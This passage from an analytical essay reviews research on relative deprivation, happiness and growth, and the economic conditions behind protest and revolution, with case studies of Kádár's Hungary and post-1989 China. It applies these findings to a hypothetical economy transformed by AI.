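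Most of these studies measured what people approved of or said they would do, which overstates the link between motives and action. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people, and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. Injustice correlated at 0.39 with attitudes and intentions but only 0.25 with behaviour, and the gap for efficacy was about as wide. Only 35 of the 259 results on injustice came from non-Western countries, so the research offers little evidence about the places where protest is most dangerous.

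Correlations can't show that feeling deprived makes people protest. Someone may join a march to please a friend and learn there how badly the government treats people like her. People who follow politics closely may also be more likely both to notice inequality and to demonstrate. Smith and colleagues found that studies that followed people over time gave about the same average result as one-off surveys, and van Zomeren and colleagues found no difference between studies that could establish cause and those that couldn't. These findings are reassuring, but in the larger collection only nine of the 259 results on injustice could establish cause.

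Two surveys taken in 2020 suggest that the grievances behind protest need not be about money. Lalot, Marinthe and colleagues (2023), in *Mobilising IDEAS in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 1,536 people in Scotland, Wales and Kent about opposing the government's pandemic rules. People were more willing to act if they thought the government was harming the UK population as a whole, while a sense of personal deprivation was not central. In the United States, *Neighborhood-Based Relative Deprivation and Willingness to Protest the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* found that the best predictor of willingness to protest among Joe Biden's voters was resentment about their neighbourhood's deprivation. Among Donald Trump's voters, the best predictor after the election was whether they thought the result was legitimate. This suggests that a ruler who kept everyone's income rising could still face protest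 over how he came to power.

### Whether growth makes people more satisfied

A material bargain assumes that rising consumption makes people more content. The economist Richard Easterlin questioned this in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), which described what is now called the Easterlin paradox: richer Americans said they were happier than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier since 1946, despite strong growth. He later extended the comparison to 2014, when average happiness was no higher even though real income per head had roughly tripled.

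Easterlin's explanation was social comparison. Suppose a person's satisfaction changes by

*a* × ln(growth in own income) − *b* × ln(growth in others' income),

where growth is new income divided by old, and *a* and *b* are the weights the person gives to each. If one person's income doubles and nobody else's changes, her satisfaction rises by 0.69*a*. If everyone's income doubles, it rises by only 0.69(*a* − *b*), which is nothing at all if *a* and *b* are equal. Richer people would always be happier than poorer ones, but growth would make nobody happier.

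In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data from many more countries to argue that there was no paradox. They found that a doubling of income went with a rise in satisfaction of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, both between countries and within them, which left little room for comparison with others to cancel the benefit. They also showed that the survey questions in Japan, a famous example of growth without happiness, had changed over time, and that satisfaction had risen while the wording stayed the same. They accepted that the United States was an exception.

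Easterlin and several colleagues replied in 2010 with figures from 37 countries, each covering at least 12 years. Happiness had not risen more in countries that grew faster over the long run. The researchers agreed that happiness falls in slumps and then recovers, but said their critics had mistaken these short swings for a lasting trend. In 2020 Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor defended the paradox on the same grounds.

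In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik suggested that people redefine the scale they use to rate their lives as life improves, so a seven out of ten today describes a better life than a seven did in the 1950s. They adjusted for this using old American surveys that had also asked people to rate their lives in the past, and found that Americans' well-being had risen substantially up to the early 2000s.

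This adjustment may matter less for political stability than for measuring welfare. If people judge their lives by today's standards in surveys, they may do the same when they vote. Both sides also accept that slumps reduce satisfaction. Using surveys from more than 150 countries, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues found in 2018 that satisfaction was over twice as sensitive to shrinking economies as to growing ones. A ruler could therefore earn little goodwill from a long boom and lose it quickly in a recession, as Davies's J-curve implies.

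Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) estimated the two weights more directly. He matched Americans' survey answers to average earnings in their local areas, each with at least 100,000 people. People with richer neighbours were less happy than others with the same income. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered people's happiness about as much as an equal fall in their own earnings, so *a* and *b* in the formula would be about equal. The effect was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours.

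Senik had found the opposite in Russia in the 1990s, where people were more satisfied when others with similar qualifications earned more. She thought that, in such an unstable economy, people took others' pay as a sign of their own prospects. This fits Hirschman's tunnel effect. AI could make other economies just as hard to predict. *Poor Prospects—Not Inequality—Motivate Political Violence* (Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen, 2022) also gives expectations more weight than income gaps. An AI boom might offer people excellent prospects as consumers but very poor ones in their careers, and the paper's argument doesn't settle which would matter more.

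With equal weights, the result in the earlier hypothetical society depends entirely on whom people compare themselves with. Members of the public who compared themselves only with one another would be as satisfied as before, because all their incomes had doubled. If they compared themselves with average income in the whole society, which rose 21.6-fold, they would feel as bad as if they had lost nine-tenths of their own income while everyone else's stayed the same. However, Luttmer studied ordinary differences between places, which are much smaller than this gap.

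### Goods that machines cannot multiply

Resentment is only one reason to care about relative position. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch divided the economy into a material part, which can grow almost without limit, and a positional part, which can't. Positional goods include quiet houses near a city, senior jobs and degrees that impress employers. If everyone gets a degree, employers ask for a higher one, which Hirsch compared to a crowd where everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

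Cheaper manufactured goods can intensify competition for positional goods, because people who spend less on furniture and clothes can bid more for houses by the sea. Suppose both groups in the hypothetical society spend a quarter of their income on the best building sites.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public's spending on sites | 20 | 40 |
| Elite's spending on sites | 5 | 500 |
| Price of a site, with the starting price as 1 | 1 | 21.6 |
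| Public's share of the sites | 80% | about 7% |

The public has twice as much money but can afford less than a tenth as many sites as before. This probably exaggerates the loss, because a small elite can use only so many houses, and people who already own a good site don't have to sell it. Fast transport can bring more places within reach of a city, and people can compete for status in sport or music instead of wealth. But political influence is also positional. If a few people can decide what the government does, everyone else has less say, however much they own.

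In a study published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two societies with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income with the higher rank. Rank mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

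The respondents were people at an elite university making hypothetical choices, and many might have taken the larger income if the offer had been real. In the richer society, they would also have earned less than nearly everyone they met, whereas an AI boom might leave most neighbours on similar incomes. But losing a career means losing praise from supervisors and colleagues. The respondents cared about that praise more than they cared about holidays, and a government can't replace it with money.

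### The Yellow Vests

In November 2018, French drivers angry about fuel costs put on the yellow safety jackets that the law required them to carry and began blocking roundabouts. Their protests had no leaders and became the largest challenge to a French government since 1968. About 70% of the public sympathised. *Bottom-up Populism* (Lüders, Urbanska and colleagues, 2021) notes that wealth inequality had not been rising sharply, although tax changes had hit people with low incomes hardest.

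Lüders and colleagues surveyed 562 people at the height of the protests, asking them to compare themselves with most French people, and the French with immigrants. They also asked how angry respondents felt when comparing most French people with the ruling elite. Anger at the elite was by far the best predictor of populist attitudes, such as the belief that politicians should do only what the people want. Together with political ideology, the three comparisons explained 58% of the variation in these attitudes.

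The comparisons explained less than 9% of the differences in how many days people had spent protesting. Lüders and colleagues had expected anger at the elite to predict protest best, but it did no better than the other comparisons. One reason may be that almost everyone in the survey was angry. The average answer was 2.7 on a scale that stopped at 3, and a feeling that nearly everyone shares can't explain why some people protest and others don't.

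The survey probably overstates the link between populism and comparison with the elite. The researchers asked about anger only in that comparison, and a person who is angry with the elite will almost inevitably agree with statements that criticise it. They also recruited people through Facebook and personal contacts, so the sample doesn't represent France. Still, the movement shows that comparison with a distant elite can bring together people who disagree about nearly everything else, including supporters of the far left and the far right.

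### A contented majority and an aggrieved minority

Average satisfaction can hide who is unhappy. Griffin, Kiewiet de Jonge and Velasco-Guachalla (2020), in *Deprivation in the Midst of Plenty*, combined surveys from 84 democracies and partial democracies between 1977 and 2010. They found more nonviolent protest in countries whose citizens differed widely in how much they felt they had to complain about. Protest was most likely where average grievance was low but these differences were large.

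Suppose all ten citizens of one country rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10, while in another country eight answer 8 and two answer 3. Both countries average 7, but only the second has a deeply unhappy minority. According to the theory of relative deprivation, seeing so many contented people should make that minority angrier. It may also turn to protest because it can't win an election.

*Inequality, Polarisation, and Protest*, an earlier paper by Griffin and Kiewiet de Jonge, used data from 115 countries and measured polarisation by how much people disagreed about the way democracy was working. More unequal countries were more polarised, but only polarisation predicted protest. This could help explain why research has found such weak links between inequality and protest, since a wide income gap may cause little trouble while people agree about whether the system is working. It is uncertain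 whether polarisation causes protest, however, because protests can divide a country that used to agree, and rival parties may stir up both.

If an AI boom ruined a few professions but left everyone else satisfied, the country would resemble those with the most protest. If AI took influence away from nearly everyone at once, people might largely agree about what they had lost, and these findings would predict less protest.

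## Statistics on growth, income and revolution across countries

Surveys are rarely done during revolutions, so researchers study when governments are most at risk by comparing many countries over many years. The clearest finding is that revolutions are more likely when the economy has recently done badly. The evidence that rich countries are safer is weaker and depends on the kind of unrest.

### Early tests of the J-curve

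The first tests of deprivation theories covered one country at a time. Snyder and Tilly's 1972 study, which found no J-curve in French collective violence, measured hardship with indicators such as food prices and industrial production. Government repression and struggles for national power, such as elections, predicted the violence better than hardship did. However, most of the violence was clashes much smaller than the revolutions Davies wanted to explain.

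Davies had also applied the J-curve to the riots in Black neighbourhoods of American cities in the 1960s. In 1977 Abraham Miller, Louis Bolce and Mark Halligan tested this claim with survey data and rejected it. But a single country has too few revolutions or waves of riots to show whether a pattern is a coincidence.

### The slump or the boom before it

Knutsen (2014), in *Income Growth and Revolutions*, used data on 150 countries from 1919 to 2003 to estimate how the probability of a revolution in a given country and year varied with income and recent growth. Low short-term growth raised the probability that people would attempt a revolution and that one would succeed.

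Revolutions were also more common after J-curves, as Davies would predict. But every J-curve includes a slump, and slumps make revolution more likely even without an earlier boom. Testing whether the boom matters means comparing slumps that followed a boom with slumps that didn't. The invented figures below show how many revolutions there might be per 100 years of a country's history if only the slump mattered.

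| | After long growth | Without long growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slump | 3 | 3 |
| No slump | 1 | 1 |

Slumps without a boom beforehand are just as dangerous as J-curve years, shown in the top left. If disappointed expectations added to the danger, the top left figure would be clearly higher than the one beside it. A researcher who compared J-curve years only with years without a slump would find three times as many revolutions and might take this as support for Davies's theory.

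Knutsen's results resemble the pattern in the table. He concludes that the higher risk after J-curves is largely due to the economic crisis rather than the sequence of rise and fall. He reaches the same conclusion about Gurr's decremental deprivation, in which people's expectations stay the same while conditions worsen.

This result weakens Davies's theory but doesn't refute it, because growth figures don't measure what people expected, and some booms may have raised hopes much more than others. For an AI boom, the result suggests that a crash would be dangerous mainly because of the crash itself, rather than the growth before it. It also gives rulers little reason to count on gratitude. If years of growth earned them lasting goodwill, slumps after a boom should be safer than other slumps, and Knutsen's results show no sign of that.

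The timing of bad years seems to matter more than average growth. *Wealth and Rebellion* (Ustyuzhanin, 2024) found no clear link between average growth over five years and unarmed revolutions (mass attempts to overthrow a government mostly without weapons). An average can hide a crisis, since a country that grows by 5% for four years and then shrinks by 10% has the same average growth, 2%, as one that grows by 2% every year.

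### Whether slumps cause unrest or unrest causes slumps

Revolutions also damage economies. Strikes close factories, tourists stay away and investors move their money abroad. *Business Cycles with Revolutions* (Kent and Phan, 2014) studied mass unrest around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that it did about as much economic harm as a moderate disaster. A revolution may therefore be the cause of a slump in the same year.

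Many researchers deal with this by using growth from the year before. That only partly solves the problem, because people can anticipate unrest. Kent and Phan found that even the estimated probability of unrest had a significant effect on the economy. If investors leave because they expect a revolution, the slump will come before the revolution even though it didn't cause it.

A better solution is to study slumps that start abroad. Treisman (2011), in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, used growth in each country's trading partners to identify them. When those partners fall into recession, the country exports less, whatever its citizens think of their government. He found that slow growth of this kind made a country's leader more likely to lose office.

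Paul Burke and Andrew Leigh took a similar approach in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (2010), using rainfall, temperature and commodity prices to isolate changes in growth that politics had not caused. In 154 countries between 1963 and 2007, faster growth made moves towards democracy less likely in the short run. Downturns caused by bad weather seemed especially important for the timing of these moves.

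These results make it more plausible that slumps cause political change, but they concern changes of leader and moves towards democracy, which often happen without a revolution. Bad weather also does the most economic harm in farming countries. A failed harvest makes people hungry as well as poorer, so its political effects may differ from those of a fall in the value of AI companies.

### What kind of change follows a slump

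A government in trouble can give way to democracy or to a harsher government. *Income Shocks, Inequality, and Democracy* (Kotschy and Sunde, 2021) found that inequality affects which is more likely. The study covered severe downturns between 1960 and 2014, defined as income per head falling at least 5% below its trend. Such downturns occurred in fewer than one in twenty of the years studied. In the recession that began in 2008, most Western countries stayed within 2–3% of their trend, and even Greece only just passed the 5% mark in 2011.

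In the few years after a severe downturn, democracy became more likely in countries with high inequality and less likely in countries with low inequality. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy had no systematic effect. Severe downturns were also more likely to set off riots in unequal countries, and the transitions to democracy that followed were more often peaceful than violent. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites give people the vote when they fear a revolution.

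Because Kotschy and Sunde measure downturns against a trend, a country could in principle count as having a downturn while still getting richer. If people were used to 15% growth and got 5% in one year, income would be almost 9% below the old trend. But their method lets the trend bend when growth slows, so the measured shock would be smaller. Nobody has tested whether a slowdown from such high growth would have the same political effect as a real fall in income.

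*Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within*, by Knutsen and Djuve, reports a less hopeful result. It covers more than 2,000 regimes in about 200 countries between 1789 and 2018, and examines political changes that people already in government helped to bring about. These changes were more common during economic crises, but the study found a systematic link only for changes that were not moves towards greater freedom, such as self-coups, in which leaders illegally extend their own powers.

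The two findings can both be true, since many democratic transitions are forced on a government from outside. But they suggest that a frightened elite may use a crisis to take more power, rather than share it as the elite does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Automated police would make this easier, and an elite that had recently lost a lot of money might be less willing to keep paying the public.

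### Why dictators benefit from growth

Treisman argues that growth can make a dictator safer in the short run but make dictatorship harder to sustain in the long run. At first, growth makes a ruler more popular, which discourages rivals, and brings in revenue to spend on supporters or repression. Over decades, it produces a population that is better educated, better connected and more eager to take part in politics. A dictator who pursues growth only to stay in office may therefore unintentionally prepare the country for democracy.

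Some dictators avoid development that could strengthen their opponents. President Mobutu let Zaire's roads decay, which made it harder for opponents to organise. But South Korea under Park Chung-hee and Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew both grew by an average of more than 6% a year.

Treisman tested the long-run effect with data going back to 1820, rating countries' institutions by their Polity scores. Among countries that were not yet democracies, income had almost no relation to the score one year later, but the relation was much stronger over longer periods. On a scale from 0 to 100, his estimates imply that a doubling of income went with a score about 10 points higher after ten years and 18 points higher after twenty. But the estimate for fifteen years was smaller and could have been due to chance, and he found no link when he used only data from 1960 to 2000. Debowicz and colleagues, whose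 data cover almost the same years, found only small effects of income on democracy.

The delay occurs because higher income usually leads to democracy only after a leader has fallen, and has almost no detectable effect while the same leader stays in office. Worldwide recessions remove many leaders at around the same time, which helps explain why democracy tends to spread in waves. The kind of government that follows depends on how developed the country is. In the 1930s, the Great Depression brought down leaders in several poor democracies, and dictatorships took over.

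AI might preserve the short-run part of this pattern better than the long-run part. An economic boom would still make rulers popular and fund repression. But past growth required an educated workforce, so governments had to provide schools. If machines did the work, a country could become very rich without giving its rulers this reason to educate the public. People might still use AI to educate themselves, though rulers could restrict what it taught them.

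### The income at which revolution is most likely

If growth protects rulers in the short run, we might expect countries that are already rich to be safe. Korotayev and colleagues tested Olson and Huntington's view that middle-income countries are the least stable. They divided countries into three equal groups by income and compared the groups' average scores on an index of unrest from 1960 to 2014. The index combines events such as coups, riots, strikes and demonstrations.

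| Income per head, in 2011 dollars | Average unrest score |
|---|---|
| Up to $3,250 | 1,037 |
| $3,250 to $11,600 | 1,229 |
| Above $11,600 | 812 |

Middle-income countries have the highest score, but it is only 18.5% higher than that of poor countries, and the statistical evidence for the difference is borderline. The difference is clearer for rich countries, which are calmer and score about a third lower than middle-income countries.

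The single index combines kinds of unrest that vary with income in very different ways. Coups and coup attempts become steadily rarer as income rises, with their average score falling from 0.28 in the poorest countries to 0.03 in the richest. Because poor countries have so many coups, the combined index understates the middle-income peak in other kinds of unrest. Strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations increase strongly as poor countries develop but decline only weakly as countries become rich, so wealth seems to protect governments from them much less than from coups.

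Researchers have also disagreed about how income affects revolutions because they often grouped armed and unarmed ones together. Most agree that civil war becomes less likely as income rises. Many studies had found no effect of income on unarmed revolutions, but Ustyuzhanin noticed that they had tested for a straight-line relationship. If risk first rises and then falls as income grows, a straight line fitted to the data can be nearly flat.

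He tested this with two lists of unarmed revolutions between 1950 and 2019. One includes 239 campaigns, and the other, which counts only serious attempts to overthrow the government, includes 126. Straight-line models showed no link with income on either list, but a curve that peaks at middle incomes fitted both. He estimated the peak at roughly $8,000 to $11,000 per person in 2017 prices, depending on the list and on how he filled gaps in the data. A machine-learning method that did not assume a particular curve produced a similar shape.

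Ustyuzhanin, Fain and Korotayev (2026), in *Economic development and revolutions*, again found this pattern and explained it by two opposing effects of development. Development gives governments more resources to stop a revolt and people more to lose from one. It also provides what peaceful movements need, including educated people who want political rights and the means to organise. People in poor countries lack those means, while people in rich countries face a strong government and have more to lose. People in middle-income countries have enough resources to organise and still have much to gain.

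The risk falls moderately beyond the peak. Ustyuzhanin's estimates imply that the odds of an unarmed revolution are roughly a quarter to a half lower at $40,000 a head than at the peak, and roughly half to three-quarters lower at $80,000. Doubling a rich country's income would therefore make it safer on average, though few countries have been rich enough to test the upper end of the curve. These figures mostly compare rich countries with poor ones in the same year. Good courts and honest officials might have made a country both rich and calm, and an AI boom would not automatically provide them. His models adjust for democracy and corruption, but they can't adjust for everything that makes a country stable.

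Korotayev, Sawyer and Romanov (2021) found similarly mixed effects on protest. Protest tends to increase with income, largely because development brings education, cities and democracy. Once they adjusted for these changes, higher income was associated with less protest, which supports the idea that comfort itself is calming. If an AI boom made people richer without making them freer or better able to organise, these results would predict less protest than past development produced.

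Knutsen is more doubtful about the benefits of income. He found some evidence that revolution attempts are rarer in richer countries, but it was not robust, and the link may come from oil income in particular. Income level had no overall effect on whether revolutions succeeded, though it seemed to protect democracies more than dictatorships. If oil income explains why attempts are rarer, it may be because governments can use it to buy support or pay for repression without relying on taxpayers, as they might with AI profits. Ustyuzhanin found fewer unarmed revolutions in countries that produced more oil per person, but only when using the longer list.

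### Revolutions are rare

Even in middle-income countries, most years pass without a revolution. On the stricter of Ustyuzhanin's lists, an unarmed revolution began in about 1.3% of the country-years he studied. At that rate, a country has a 12% chance of a revolution within a decade. Doubling the annual risk would raise that chance to 23%, so the country would still probably have none. Ten years without a revolution under a new kind of AI-rich government would therefore be weak evidence that its bargain with the public was working.

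With so few events, results can depend heavily on which ones are counted. The longer list includes protests in Belarus in 2006 that lasted a few days and mostly drew only a few hundred people. It also dates the movement against Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak from 2007, while the stricter list starts with the mass uprising of 2011, so a researcher looking for a slump just before the revolution would examine different years depending on the list. Korotayev and colleagues say that most of the "revolutions" in another widely used database are actually coups.

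Missing data can also distort results. Only about two-thirds of the records Ustyuzhanin wanted to use were complete, and poor dictatorships are especially likely to have gaps. He filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which strengthened his results. Estimating was better than leaving those countries out, but economic figures from dictatorships may be unreliable even when they are complete.

### Inequality between people and between groups

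Studies of civil war have usually found that a country's overall income inequality has little or no effect. Lars-Erik Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug argued in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013) that this is because the usual measures ignore which ethnic groups the rich and poor belong to. Suppose two countries each have two people earning 10 and two earning 30. In the first, each of two ethnic groups has one rich and one poor member. In the second, one group has both rich people and the other has both poor people. Standard measures of income inequality are the same for both countries, but only the second has an income gap between groups.

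Cederman and his colleagues estimated the wealth of ethnic groups by combining maps of where they lived with local economic data. Groups poorer than the national average were more likely to fight a civil war, as were groups shut out of government. This fits the survey evidence that people protest more over group grievances than over personal ones. A poor ethnic group may already have leaders, a shared language and a home region, which make rebellion easier to organise.

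In the hypothetical AI society, the losers would be nearly everyone and would not have such ties. That could make even an enormous gap less dangerous than a smaller one between ethnic groups. The risk would be higher if most of the owners came from one ethnic group or region, or if the government shared AI profits with some groups but not others. Civil war is also only one kind of revolt, and is much rarer in rich countries.

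More recent research suggests that extreme inequality may protect an elite from revolution. Ustyuzhanin, Fain and Korotaev (2025), in *Impact of Economic Inequality on the Probability of Revolutionary Events*, examined most countries between 1995 and 2021. Both armed and unarmed revolutions became more likely as wealth inequality rose to a certain level, and less likely beyond it. The researchers argue that a very rich elite can afford to suppress its opponents or buy some of them off. Income inequality followed the same pattern for armed revolutions but had no clear link with unarmed ones.

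This resembles the bargaining model in which a very rich elite prefers repression to democracy. It also suggests that the riskiest stage of an AI boom might come while wealth is concentrating, before the elite is rich enough to control or pay everyone else. But this explanation is harder to establish than the curve, because countries with extreme wealth inequality may have avoided unrest for other reasons.

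Revolution became more likely as access to education and healthcare became more unequal, with no such turning point. One explanation is that an elite can use money to suppress or buy off opponents, but can't use its own good schools and hospitals that way. A government with plentiful AI could probably provide good teaching and medical advice to everyone quite cheaply. If this result holds, doing so might calm people more than narrowing the income gap would, although better-educated people might also be better at organising.

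### National growth and household income

Faster growth might also make up for lost freedom. Robert MacCulloch and Silvia Pezzini studied surveys of 130,000 people in 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. According to *Global correlation between GDP per capita and the level of sociopolitical destabilization*, they found that losing one point on a freedom index raised support for revolution by 4%, and that offsetting this would take 14% economic growth. Hardly any past government could deliver that, but it falls within Amodei's forecast of 10–20% a year.

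However, the public might see little of that growth. MacCulloch and Pezzini's figure, like almost all the statistics on growth and revolution, is based on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. GDP includes company profits and investment as well as what households can spend. In the hypothetical society described earlier, total income could grow by 20% a year while the public's income grew by only 4%. The national economy and household budgets have usually moved together, but whether 4% would offset a loss of freedom depends on which of the two people respond to.

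GDP could even rise while most people's incomes fall. Suppose the public earns 80 and the elite 20. If the public's income falls by 5% to 76 while the elite's rises by 60% to 32, total income grows by 8%. A researcher using GDP would classify any revolt that followed as happening during rapid growth, even though most households had suffered a serious loss. GDP can also miss improvements, because a free AI doctor or tutor may add little to it but greatly improve people's lives.

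These differences between GDP and household welfare would matter more as labour's share of income fell. No large country has grown by 15–20% a year for decades, and none has paid its workers as little as 7% of national income. Ustyuzhanin's curve and Knutsen's estimates come from economies in which most people's living standards depended on their work, so applying them to an AI economy assumes that people would react to payments from its owners as they have to wages. Oil exporters more closely resemble an AI economy, because their governments can pay citizens from income that few of them helped to produce, but they have not grown by 15–20% a year for long either.

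## Countries where rising consumption went with quiet: Hungary, China and the Gulf

The communist government of Hungary, the Chinese government after 1989 and most of the Gulf monarchies raised living standards while keeping people out of power, and they stayed in control for decades. All of them also used force, so it is hard to know how much of the quiet came from higher living standards.

### Hungary after 1956

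In October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government. The Soviet army crushed the revolt in November, killing about 2,500 people, and some 200,000 fled abroad. The Soviet Union installed János Kádár as the new leader. His courts imprisoned more than 20,000 people and sentenced over 200 to death, including Imre Nagy, who had been prime minister during the uprising. Most of this repression happened before living standards had improved much.

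Kádár then became more lenient. He released most political prisoners in 1963 and declared that anyone who was not against the government was with it. Earlier communist leaders had demanded enthusiasm, but Kádár asked people only to avoid certain subjects, chiefly one-party rule, the alliance with Moscow and what had really happened in 1956.

In return, life became more comfortable than in most of the Soviet bloc. Farmers had to join collectives but could keep small private plots, which produced about a third of the country's farm output on a small part of its land. From 1968 state firms no longer had to meet compulsory production targets, and shops were relatively well stocked. The number of private cars rose from about 240,000 in 1970 to a million in 1980. Hungarians could usually visit the West once every three years, if the police approved their passports.

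Hungary increasingly paid for this with foreign loans. In *Paying the Bill for Gulash-Communism*, Kornai (1997) traces the country's economic troubles from the 1956 revolution through the growth of the debt. The debt in western currencies rose from around $1 billion in the early 1970s to $9 billion in 1980 and $20 billion in 1989. That was nearly $2,000 per person, the highest in the Soviet bloc. Planners invested some of the money to make the economy productive enough to repay the loans. They chose most of these investments badly, according to Bovard's *My Hungarian Illusion*, a hostile account of the country's economic reforms.

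Real wages in Hungary peaked around 1978 and then gradually fell. Many households kept up their consumption by working longer. After their official jobs, people repaired cars, built houses or grew vegetables for sale, and from 1982 they could form small private partnerships. The extra work let them improve their lives without politics and left them little time for political activity.

Hungary had no large strikes or protests for most of the 1980s, so the quiet outlasted the growth in wages by about a decade. It ended after the government's finances and the threat of force had weakened. Reformers in the party removed Kádár in May 1988, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made it increasingly clear that his troops would not rescue governments like Hungary's. In June 1989 perhaps 200,000 people attended the reburial in Budapest of Nagy, whom nobody had been able to honour safely in public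 for three decades. That summer the party and the opposition negotiated free elections, and in 1990 the renamed ruling party won about 11% of the vote.

That result suggests that many Hungarians had put up with the party without supporting it, as Kuran's theory of hidden discontent would predict. But the same party won a majority of seats in 1994, after a deep recession. In a 2009 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Hungarians said most people were worse off economically than under communism. Many people had probably valued the steady jobs and rising consumption without believing these gave the party a right to rule.

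Kornai's account ends with the stabilisation programme of 1995, when an elected government cut spending and real wages fell by more than a tenth in a year. Hungarians were still paying for Kádár's bargain after it ended. An elite with a highly productive AI economy might not need to borrow, so it could keep such a bargain going longer.

### Rising incomes and satisfaction in China

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of protesters in Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party kept its monopoly on power and continued to ban opposition parties and independent trade unions. Incomes then grew very fast. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) puts Chinese income per head at 60 times its level when economic reform began in the late 1970s. That figure is not adjusted for inflation, but official statistics imply a rise of about 25 times in real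 terms. For long periods income per head grew by 8–9% a year, close to the lower end of Amodei's forecast for an AI economy.

Cunningham and colleagues used a survey by Harvard's Ash Center. In face-to-face interviews between 2003 and 2016, more than 31,000 people rated their satisfaction with each level of government. The table shows the percentage who were fairly or very satisfied.

| Level of government | 2003 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
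|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

Satisfaction with local government rose most, and it rose faster among poorer and inland residents than among rich and coastal ones. Many observers had expected the opposite, warning that people left behind by the boom were a "social volcano" that would eventually erupt.

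The government had started spending much more on these people. Between 2005 and 2011 the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32% to 83%. The share with none of the six kinds of insurance and welfare in the survey fell from 58% to 13%. People were also more satisfied in places that had better roads, had a smaller income gap between town and country, and spent a larger share of the local budget on education, health and welfare. Once Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for these three conditions, the additional gains in satisfaction among poorer and inland people largely disappeared. This suggests that services and a fairer distribution mattered as well as private income.

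Among people who had dealt with local officials in the past year, the share who said the officials had completely resolved their problem also rose, from 19% in 2004 to 56% in 2016. A government might earn some goodwill just by answering people's complaints, and AI could make that much cheaper.

The figures fit a material bargain, but not perfectly. Satisfaction with township governments fell by nine points between 2011 and 2015 and then rose by fifteen in a single year, which is too sudden for living standards to explain. The share of people who were "very satisfied" with the central government also fell, from 45% in 2009 to 32% in 2016, although the total who were satisfied hardly changed. And because the survey began fourteen years after the Beijing killings, it can't show what kept people quiet in the 1990s, when fear may have mattered more.

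### From trust in effort to complaints about opportunity

The sociologist Martin King Whyte investigated why China's growing inequality had not caused mass unrest. He and his colleagues ran national surveys in 2004, 2009 and 2014, interviewing about 2,500 to 3,300 people each time. Mazzocco and Kennedy explain in *Is It Me or the Economic System?* that most respondents thought people were poor because they lacked ability, effort or education. Unequal opportunity ranked only fifth among the reasons, and an unfair economic system ranked ninth.

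Most families were also doing better. Whyte told Feng (2024), in *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows*, that "very large majorities" had said they were better off than five years earlier. Whyte's *Sub-optimal institutions but superior growth* compares the opportunities of the reform years with those of the last years under Mao, a low reference point because ambitious people then had few ways to get ahead. Someone who remembered that time could accept a neighbour's new wealth as a sign of what was now possible, as in the first stage of Hirschman's tunnel effect.

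By 2023 unequal opportunity had become the most common explanation for poverty, and an unfair economic system had risen to third. The share of respondents who thought lack of effort was an important cause of poverty fell from well over 60% in 2014 to 33% in 2023. Agreement that effort is always rewarded fell from 62% to 28%. People at every income level were more likely than before to say that their family's finances had got worse. Michael Alisky, Scott Rozelle and Whyte reported in *Getting Ahead in Today's China* (2025) that people also expected less income growth.

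The change in opinion is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The earlier surveys were in person, while the 2023 surveys used an online app, which may have attracted different people or made respondents more willing to criticise. There were no surveys between 2014 and 2023, so the researchers can't tell how much of the change came from slower growth and how much from the harsh Covid controls of 2022.

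Hirschman's theory predicts anger at this stage, but Mazzocco and Kennedy report that Whyte and his colleagues do not foresee major instability and think people are more likely to withdraw than to rebel. Some Chinese people call this "lying flat", meaning they refuse to compete for careers and possessions. The government treats it as a threat. According to Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens*, China's security ministry ran a campaign in 2026 that blamed foreign forces for spreading the attitude, and censors removed the jokes people posted in reply. An elite with an automated economy could ignore people who lie flat, because their withdrawal would no longer hurt the economy.

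### How honest people are in Chinese surveys

Researchers use list experiments to find out how much fear inflates such figures, because the method lets people express an opinion without revealing it to anyone. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked one group how many of four kinds of people they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. If the first group trusted 2.5 items on average and the second 3.27, about 77% of people trust the central government, though researchers cannot tell which ones.

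Their 2018 survey of 1,602 internet users gave an estimate of 76.7% by the indirect method, compared with 90.4% when they asked directly. For local government, the gap was only about five points. China's legislature had just approved removing the president's term limit. Support for the change was almost 60% when they asked directly but about 37% by the indirect method. The 37% estimate is imprecise, and true support could have been slightly above half.

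Nicholson and Huang conclude that trust in the central government is exaggerated but largely genuine. The earlier list experiments they describe differ widely on how much direct questions understate distrust. One that used face-to-face interviews found a gap of only four points, while two online experiments found gaps of 25 and 28 points. Even a 28-point gap leaves a majority that trusts the government, provided people believed that their indirect answers were anonymous.

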